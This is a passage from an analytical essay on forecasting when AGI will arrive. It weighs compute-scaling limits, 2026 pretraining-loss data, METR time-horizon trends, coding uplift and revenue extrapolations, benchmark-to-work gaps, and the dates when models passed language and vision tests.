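Participants in the LessWrong thread disagreed about where growth would have to stop. Perez thought that developers could make models 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, or 175 trillion parameters, before they had serious difficulty moving data between chips. Modelling tricks such as mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each token, would multiply the effective size by another 100. The total increase would be five orders of magnitude. Because of this limit, Perez thought the prosaic route of scaling was quite unlikely to produce AGI if it had not done so by about 2037.

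Perez had taken the hardware limit largely from conversations with Tim Dettmers, a researcher on large language models and the chips that run them. Dettmers was much more pessimistic. Nobody can build structures smaller than atoms, a chip can dissipate only a limited amount of heat, and signals between chips cannot travel faster than light. Doubling the number of processors sometimes doubled the training time instead of halving it. Dettmers considered two more orders of magnitude realistic, with perhaps another one or two from designs such as mixture of experts, and concluded that AGI was physically impossible on conventional computers. This conclusion rested partly on a definition of AGI that allowed no silly mistakes. Under a laxer definition, Dettmers roughly agreed with Perez.

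Another commenter replied that these were limits of current products, not of physics. Stacked memory, chips packaged together and optical links could all move data faster. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, and light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time, so even a computer the size of the moon need not be slower than a brain. The commenter thought a Manhattan Project-scale effort could plausibly reach a quintillion parameters, about ten million times as many as GPT-3, within 15 years.

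AI training soon used up Dettmers's two orders of magnitude. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, that comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on the order of 100 times the computation used to train GPT-3. Models kept improving well past that point, so Dettmers was wrong about what physical limits would prevent.

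The models that the optimists described have not arrived either. Models with several trillion parameters became practical only in late 2025, and they are tens of times larger than GPT-3, far short of 1,000 times. Developers had found better uses for the computation, first in training on more data for each parameter and then in reinforcement learning. The commenter's forecast runs until 2035, but parameter count, which all three had argued about, turned out to be a poor guide to ability.

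Even training computation was a misleading guide to progress for a while. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly all disappointed with their latest large runs in late 2024. GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. According to Transformer, this was because a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs at least 200,000 chips, close to half of what OpenAI had at the start of 2025, and because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. Ability kept improving in the meantime, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three of its four measures at about the time that reasoning models appeared.

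### The loss data of 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code. Until then, outsiders mostly had to infer progress in pretraining from estimates of computation. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

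The usual method of extrapolation works for loss as well as FLOP. OpenAI's best internal model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November. At the new rate, the company would enter Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 between February and late March 2027. At the old rate, it would take until 2028 or 2029. Ordinary scaling laws do not predict this acceleration. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, loss should fall by slightly less each year.

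The LessWrong user gw offers a mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that in early 2026 it fixed the problem, applied the research accumulated over that time all at once, and then used its spare computing power for several larger runs. If so, the slope since February mostly reflects catching up and will not last.

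Anthropic's figures give this some support. Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, published them on 4 December, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the values. The loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, about 0.020 a year, and then to 0.225 in the best internal model of November, about 0.043 a year. The rate of decline therefore roughly doubled, which can be compared with the change at OpenAI even though the two companies use different tests and their losses cannot be compared directly. Losses fell faster at both companies in 2026, but a sevenfold increase in speed looks peculiar to OpenAI.

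OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons of loss across the change. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but concedes it is possible. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could achieve on the test, and small falls in loss near that floor might represent large gains in ability.

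Loss also doesn't measure the effects of anything done after pretraining, which matters more for a forecast of AGI. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
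| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, reinforcement learning added 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 but a worse score. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. A timeline also needs a second input, which follows no comparable law. 机器之心 notes that METR found no acceleration in ability to match the acceleration in loss, so it would be a mistake to make a timeline seven times faster.

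The original method also overestimates the computation used to train these models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Growth of 3.6-fold a year from GPT-4 would imply about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by now, over twenty times as much. To reach the frontier with less, Anthropic must have improved its algorithms faster than the standard figure, or reinforcement learning must have added gains that the figure doesn't include.

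Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. Experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning would still require computing power, so a forecaster would do better to track a company's total computing power than its largest run.

### Room for growth to 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study of physical limits, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, around 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Electricity was the tightest constraint, followed by the supply of advanced chips. The stock of training data would allow somewhat larger runs, provided that models could learn from images and video as well as text, and delays in moving data around the chips were the loosest constraint. Extending the growth trend from GPT-4 gives roughly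 the same figure during 2030, so this analysis suggests that physical limits would not stop growth before then.

It is less certain whether anybody will pay for such a run, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if somebody does, spending cannot keep multiplying for much longer. If a run costs $1 billion today and spending grows 2.5-fold a year, the equivalent run will cost about $100 billion in five years and $1.5 trillion in eight.

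If growth in computing power slows after 2030, late arrival dates move much later. In the earlier example, raising the requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁶ FLOP added 2.9 years, moving the date from the end of 2030 to late 2033. Suppose instead that computation grows only 1.4-fold a year from 2031, because chips get cheaper but budgets stay flat. The extra three orders of magnitude then take 4.8 years. If the rate of algorithmic progress (in orders of magnitude per year) also halves because researchers have less new computing power for experiments, the delay is nearly eight years and AGI arrives in 2038. A compute-based forecast should therefore put a lot of probability on the years of fast growth and spread the rest thinly over the decades after them.

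Companies might also slow down on purpose. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, and commit not to cross them until they can monitor their models better. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has said it will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. A six-week delay hardly affects a forecast measured in years, but a binding limit on loss would invalidate any extrapolation of loss past that limit. Such a limit might still not stop AGI, because, Kaplan objects, developers would respond by putting far more reinforcement learning into smaller models, whose ability would keep rising while their loss stayed within the limit.

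## Extrapolating measured ability to a threshold

Forecasters can also extrapolate ability directly, without using computing power in the calculation. They need a measure of ability that has risen steadily for years and a level that would count as reaching the milestone. Most benchmarks are unsuitable because models go from very poor to nearly perfect scores within a few years, and the next benchmark has a different scale. Perez had no suitable measure in 2020 and had to estimate intuitively how far GPT-3 was from human level.

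METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is the closest thing to such a measure. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that any task can be ranked by how long it takes a person. One chart can therefore show both GPT-2, which in 2019 managed tasks of about two seconds, and models that write whole programs.

### How METR measures a time horizon

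METR first measures how long each task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR then runs each model six times on every task. Software scores the runs, and staff check them for cheating by the model.

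The next step is to fit a curve that relates the model's success to the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original version as

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task of length t, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of success. The number α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

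If β is about 0.69, each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success. Suppose a model with this β has a 50% horizon of eight hours. Its odds are even at eight hours, 2 to 1 at four hours and 4 to 1 at two hours. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is two hours. For a 99% chance, the task would have to take less than five minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take a large number of very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

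A model's time horizon refers to how long tasks take a person. The model itself is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. An eight-hour horizon means that the model succeeds at about half of eight-hour tasks on average, but its chance on a particular task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. A long task must also be one connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks.

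### The measurements so far

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced the method. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The 170 tasks came from two existing sets, HCAST and RE-Bench, and a new set of very short tasks. In early 2026 METR enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

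The doubling time depends heavily on where the fit begins:

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the old results for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Changing the tasks moved the estimate by about a fifth, while changing the first year more than halved it. Either growth sped up around 2024 or the last few models happened to do well, and with so few models it was hard to tell which.

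By spring 2026 even the larger collection had too few hard tasks to measure the best models precisely. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), gives its confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. To estimate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and the best models were failing few of them. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

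Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore used new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The current figures, which they reported in November, are horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from one hour in March 2025, it would have reached only about seven hours by then.

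Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but increases steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may exaggerate the trend since 2023, because GPT-4 started that period at about four minutes and its successors still had the easy range to cross. It does not explain the recent pace, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, were both beyond that range. They came out nine months apart, which implies one doubling every 3.7 months.

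The human completion times are another weak point, since METR treats each one as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty included. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two engineers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. This is tolerable for a forecast, since it amounts to only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. A worse possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

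### From a horizon to a date

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the date of the milestone is

date = now + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. If the milestone is an AI that succeeds at half of the projects that take a person a year, the horizon has to grow from 27 hours to 2,000, a factor of 74, or 6.2 doublings. The milestone would arrive in 22 months, around October 2028, if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and in 43 months, around July 2030, if each takes seven.

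No measurement shows that a working year is the right threshold. One could argue for a month, because few people work for a year without asking a colleague something, or for ten years, because some projects draw on a career's worth of knowledge. The table below gives dates for all three thresholds, counting from METR's November report. The middle column uses METR's 131 days, or 4.3 months.

| Threshold | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
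|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | September 2027 | October 2027 | June 2028 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | February 2029 | July 2030 |
| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | September 2029 | April 2030 | June 2032 |

A forecaster can turn a grid like this into a distribution by weighting each row and column. Suppose the work year gets half the weight among the three thresholds, 3.6 months gets half among the three doubling times, and the others get a quarter each. The cell for a work year at 3.6 months then has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%. Adding up the cells in order of date gives a 19% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028, 75% by the end of 2029 and 94% by the end of 2030.

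Most published models do the same calculation by Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a threshold and a doubling time at random, calculates the resulting date, repeats this thousands of times and counts how many dates fall before each year. Unlike a grid, this method lets inputs take any value and can handle dozens of them. The result still reflects only the uncertainty that the modeler included. The 94% by 2030 is far too confident because the weights above allow for no error in the 27 hours, no change in the pace, and no difference between benchmark tasks and real ones.

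The method has done reasonably well over short periods. In early 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the forecaster in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* extrapolated to a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours soon after, the forecaster decided that the forecast had been too cautious. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original median, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. A forecast to 2,000 hours has to extend the line about six doublings beyond the data, compared with one doubling for a forecast from 12 hours to 24, so the shape of the curve matters a great deal.

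### If the doubling time changes

The main argument that time horizons will grow faster than exponentially is that an AGI could presumably do a task of any length a person could. Its horizon would then have no upper limit, and steady exponential growth never produces an unlimited horizon. A related argument is that later doublings should be easier than earlier ones, because someone who can plan and carry out a two-month project has most of the skills needed for a four-month one, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may take abilities that a model lacks altogether. AI may also speed up the research that produces its successors.

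There are also good reasons to expect growth to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argues that horizons were growing about tenfold a year because developers were rapidly moving computing power into reinforcement learning. On this argument, growth should slow in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning's share of computing power cannot keep multiplying once it is sizeable. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the pace that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, so the slowdown had not appeared by then. Very long tasks may also be hard to train on, since a model that spends weeks on a project gets only one result to learn from at the end.

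A small, regular change in the doubling time can greatly change the forecast. The table gives the months needed to reach a threshold from 27 hours if the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

| Threshold | 10% less each time | Steady | 10% more each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 8.7 | 9.5 | 10.2 |
| 2,000 hours | 17 | 22 | 29 |
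| 20,000 hours | 23 | 34 | 53 |
| No limit | 36 | Never | Never |

The shape of the trend hardly affects the date for a threshold of one work month, but it moves the date for ten work years by two and a half years. The last row applies only to the first column, where the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months.

The AI Futures Project used a curve of this kind, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as one of the possibilities behind its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. That June, the pseudonymous writer titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the curve fitted METR's past measurements poorly and that the forecast barely depended on how capable AI was at the start. Titotal also objected that a graph the forecasters had circulated did not show the curve in their model.

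The numbers above support the last objection. If today's horizon were a thousandth as long, about a minute and a half instead of about a day, a steady exponential would reach the work-year threshold three years later. The faster curve would reach it only one year later, and the date at which its horizon becomes infinite would not change. The faster curve's forecast therefore depends little on the measured horizon, even though that measurement is its main evidence.

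Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied for the group, accepting some of the errors but disagreeing that the problems made the forecast worthless. Lifland defended the curve on conceptual grounds, mainly that horizons have to become unlimited at some point if AGI is possible. That is a fair argument for some upward bend eventually, but it gives no reason to choose 10% over 3% or to start the bend now.

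The data have not settled the matter. METR found that for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. This supports titotal's view. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, called it strong evidence against the *AI 2027* curve, which predicted four hours by the end of that year. No model reached four hours in 2025, but Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts Claude Mythos Preview at that level in early 2026, only months later than the curve predicted. A steady exponential with a shorter doubling time would have passed through the same point.

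Lifland had also distrusted the old model, and in August 2026 still thought its median forecast of December 2028 for a superhuman coder was less accurate than a personal estimate of 2030. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November, METR's study inside Anthropic had persuaded Lifland to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

### Extrapolating speedup or revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons. Nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder (AC) would have, or whether any finite horizon would be long enough, and forecasters disagreed strongly about how the time-horizon curve bends. The group shifted most of the weight in its forecasts to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies.

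An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that measures AI's contribution is the uplift minus one. The simple version of the model assumes that this quantity grows exponentially:

months = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the amount by which uplift exceeds 1. That amount must grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. These take about 21 months and give an AC in May 2028.

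Kokotajlo's threshold is easier to defend than a time-horizon threshold. If AI can replace all the engineers, it must at least be multiplying their output many times over. The group's full model suggested requiring a multiplier of 32 instead of 20, but this change delays the forecast by less than four months, whereas raising the time-horizon threshold from a month of work to ten years delayed it by two years.

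Present uplift is much harder to measure than a horizon. METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study of developers, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4. The estimate of the doubling time also uses Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling every two months. Kokotajlo raised this to about 3.5 months to allow for an unusually strong model at the end of the period, then settled on five months out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

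| Present uplift | Months to 20, doubling every 5 months | Months to 20, doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 33 | 23 |
| 2 | 21 | 15 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 |

The choice between the speedups reported by METR's developers and by Anthropic's staff makes a difference of 20 months at Kokotajlo's pace. People are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and employees of a company that sells the tool are not neutral. Constant exaggeration would have a limited effect on the estimated doubling time, but exaggeration that grew with the excitement about each new model would make growth look faster than it is.

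The group's other alternative was revenue, which appears in company accounts. The leading AI developer's yearly revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extended that relation and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first had an AC. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected this to slow and assumed five- to sevenfold growth. For example, if a company would first have an AC at 20 times today's revenue, it would reach that level in 20 months at sixfold yearly growth, or 16 months at tenfold.

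Revenue also rises when a company raises its margins or gives customers a larger share of its computing power, neither of which makes its AI better at programming. There is also little reason to think that a company needs a particular income before its AI can replace its programmers. Extrapolating revenue is still useful as a check on the other methods. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave nearly the same date, although the same person had chosen the inputs to each.

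### From benchmark tasks to real work

All of this assumes that a horizon measured on METR's tasks is evidence of what AI can do in real jobs. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate a working day. Its tasks come with complete instructions, so an eight-hour task resembles what a new hire or freelancer could do in eight hours, and an employee who already knows the project might finish much sooner. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In most other kinds of work METR has examined, such as operating a computer through its screen, horizons started at very different levels but have grown at a similar pace. Horizons for driving have grown much more slowly. METR also found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when software checked it.

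The tasks are tidy even by the standards of programming. Second Thoughts notes that METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 on METR's own 16-point messiness scale, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks involve no other people or agents and rarely limit resources or penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers.

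That conclusion goes too far, because a constant gap between benchmark and workplace only makes the forecast date later. If an expert who knows the project is ten times as fast as METR's contractors, which Naam gives as the upper end of expectations, a 27-hour task on METR's scale takes the expert 2.7 hours. Making up that factor of ten takes 3.3 doublings, or 12 months.

Naam's evidence suggests a larger gap. OpenAI and Google have published how often AI agents complete the tasks that their own staff give them. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Extrapolations of METR's chart, based on models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, were 41 times the measured figure for Google and 33 times the adjusted figure for OpenAI. A factor of 33 is about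 five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap, so the argument depends on the claim that real horizons are also growing more slowly.

OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check. *Research acceleration* gives the success rates in the first two rows below. The last two rows come from drawing METR's type of curve through those rates, assuming typical task lengths of about three hours in one band and six in the other.

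| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

Two points determine such a curve exactly, so these data can't test whether its shape is right, and the 80% figures are extrapolated far beyond them. Still, October's 80% horizon is consistent with Naam's 16 minutes, and it had barely grown in seven months, as Naam argues. The 50% horizon had been doubling about every five months, which is slower than on METR's tasks, though not dramatically.

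The two findings are consistent if agents improved at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Some failures have little to do with length. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems it uses to run finished models. If agents often fail at some kinds of work even when the task is short, their overall success rate cannot reach 80% except on very short tasks, even if they improve on long ones. There may also be a selection effect, because researchers who see agents improve will give them harder tasks of the same length.

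The required reliability therefore matters more to a forecast than METR's chart suggests. From a 50% horizon of 2 hours 10 minutes, a work year is 9.8 doublings away. At five months per doubling, agents would reach it in late 2030, about two years later than the date extrapolated from the benchmark. The 80% horizon would need almost 13 doublings at 19 months each, which is 20 years. Seven months of data can't support a 20-year extrapolation, but the gap between the two results does show that a forecast for "an agent that can do a year's work" is incomplete without a success rate.

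Work that depends on judgement is even harder to put on the chart. In one of METR's new exercises, models had to design evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

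Epoch AI had earlier noted that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by rewarding correct answers. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. But the doubling time of 3.6 months comes from tasks that a computer can check. A forecaster who applies it to choosing a research direction or managing a team is guessing that judgement will improve at the same speed.

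## Judging the language and vision stages

METR's tasks are mostly programming work that a model can do in text, so a chart of time horizons gives little idea of when models will see as well as people do. No single trend covers everything a multimodal agent needs, so a forecaster can estimate separately how long each ability will take, as Perez did.

### How to give a stage a duration

The forecaster first chooses a test that would show the stage is complete, then finds how close current models are to passing it and how fast they are improving. Next, the forecaster lists bottlenecks that could slow the recent pace of improvement. Finally, the forecaster looks for a precedent, a similar step whose length we already know. Perez's reasoning about the first two stages roughly follows this pattern.

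| | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Test of completion | "Human-level" ability, with no test named | Talking about pictures and videos; solving SAT maths problems with figures |
| Starting point and trend | GPT-3, with predictable gains from making models larger | Good techniques for learning from images, and several for joining them to language |
| Main bottleneck | Moving data between chips, beyond about 1,000 times GPT-3's size | Pretraining vision and language together, which makes experiments slow and expensive, especially with video |
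| Precedent | None | ViLBERT, ten months after BERT |

The language column is weak because it lacks a test for human-level performance. Human level could mean passing professional exams or holding a conversation that nobody can tell from a person's, and models reached these two milestones two years apart.

In the vision column, the duration is hard to derive from the precedent. Google released BERT, a language model, in October 2018, and ViLBERT extended its design to images the following August. Researchers therefore took ten months to build an early joint model. Bringing one up to human level is a much bigger job, so it makes sense that Perez's median is longer. That median is four years, almost five times as long, but Perez did not explain why it should be five times rather than two or ten.

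One way to estimate the stage's length is to count research cycles. Suppose pretraining a much larger joint model doubles the cycle to 20 months, and researchers need two or three cycles to reach human level. The stage then lasts 40 to 60 months, a range that includes Perez's 48. These inputs are still guesses, but readers can dispute each one. Forecasts based on precedents tend to be too optimistic, because people remember the combinations that worked quickly and forget the ones that took a decade.

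### Two ways of joining vision to language

The method that needs less training starts with a language model that has already been trained. A separate network, the image encoder, turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network converts these into the form in which the language model receives words. In a typical use of this method, *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) froze the encoder and the language model while training the connecting network on a million captioned images. The model was then trained to follow instructions with 3.5 million examples, about 2 million of which included images. This is very little data compared with the trillions of tokens used to train a large language model.

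Many research groups can afford this method, and they can repeat it whenever a better language model comes out. A forecaster who expects the method to be good enough should therefore predict a short vision stage, perhaps a year or less.

The other method is to pretrain one model on text and images together. *ViLBERT* (2019) reports that this beat systems with separately pretrained vision and language parts by 2 to 10 percentage points on several tasks. More recently, World Labs pretrained *Atlas* (2026) from scratch on text, images, video and 3D scenes. Testing a new idea properly with joint pretraining can require another pretraining run. Few companies can pay for many of those, so a forecaster who thinks joint training is necessary should allow several years.

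Perez thought it was probably necessary, which was reasonable given ViLBERT's results. In 2020 it was less obvious how much a model could learn about the visual world from text alone. Han and colleagues pretrained language models of up to 13 billion parameters on different mixtures of text, then gave them vision. Models trained on more code, mathematics and academic writing were better at reasoning about pictures. Training on descriptions of what things look like also helped, but a small amount gave most of the benefit. Perception, the ability to identify accurately what is in a picture, depended more on the encoder and the image data.

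These models were small by today's standards, so the result may not hold for frontier models. If it does, the vision stage should be split in two. Reasoning about pictures improves with better language models and needs little extra work, while accurate perception has its own bottlenecks. A forecaster who gives both the same duration will probably predict reasoning too late and perception too early.

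### When models met the tests

Perez named no test for language, so the date depends on which one we choose. GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile on the US bar exam, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Models took longer to pass tests of conversation, and the best record of their progress is a series of Turing tests by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen.

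*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports that the best version of GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games on a public website, while real people passed in 66%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes a controlled experiment with five-minute conversations. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and real people for people 67% of the time, so the paper's title is bold given the 13-point gap.

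In the third, harder test, each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one was human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked GPT-4o, one of the baselines, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

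| Language test | Model | Date of the result | Years after Perez's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the 90th percentile on the bar exam | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.6 |
| Judges take it for a person about half the time | GPT-4 | May 2024 | 3.7 |
| Judges choose it over a real person | GPT-4.5 | March 2025 | 4.6 |

The bar exam result came almost exactly at Perez's median of 2.5 years, and the third Turing test came just after the end of the range, at 4.5 years. Even that test is an incomplete measure of language ability. Jones and Bergen found in 2024 that style and emotional tone mattered more to the result than intelligence as people usually understand it, and the test lasted only five minutes, compared with two hours of hostile questions in Metaculus's stricter version. But for everyday conversation, it is fair to say that models completed the language stage between March 2023 and March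 2025.

GPT-4 seemed to meet Perez's mathematics marker for vision at the same time as it passed the bar exam. It scored 710 out of 800 on the maths section of the SAT, around the 91st percentile, and still scored 700 after OpenAI allowed for the 7% of questions that had appeared in the training data. Judged by these exams, vision took no extra time, although Perez had allowed two to six years.

However, a version of GPT-4 that could not see images also scored 700. Most of the section can evidently be answered with little or no use of images, and a model without vision could beat the 75th percentile needed for the weaker Metaculus question. Perez had asked for problems with figures, and an overall score doesn't show how well a model does on those. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) has the same weakness. GPT-4o answered 47 of 54 maths questions correctly (87%) on a practice SAT, and the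 paper compares this with 87.5% for GPT-4. But the 87.5% appears to be GPT-4's 700 points divided by 800, not the share of questions it got right, so the comparison can't show whether vision had improved.

Brazil's university entrance exam is a better test because 43% of its maths questions require an image. *Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities on Brazilian University Admission Exams* (2023) tests the same model without images, with images, and with written captions in place of the images. On the 2023 maths exam, the model scored 55% without images, 66% with images and 75% with captions. It could apparently solve some problems from a description of the figure but not from the figure itself. This is only suggestive, because the gap between images and captions was about four questions, and there was no gap on the 2022 maths exam.

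It is even harder to put a date on the ability to discuss pictures and videos. GPT-4 could answer questions about pictures in 2023, and many models now accept video, though some receive it only as a series of still frames. A model can say something sensible about a clip long before it can understand it as well as a person would, so this marker is of little use until the forecaster decides how good the discussion has to be.

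### Ceiling and floor

Most benchmarks measure something close to a model's ceiling, meaning what it can do at its best. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure the floor, meaning what a model can do every time. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. To exclude questions that were trivial for every model, the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

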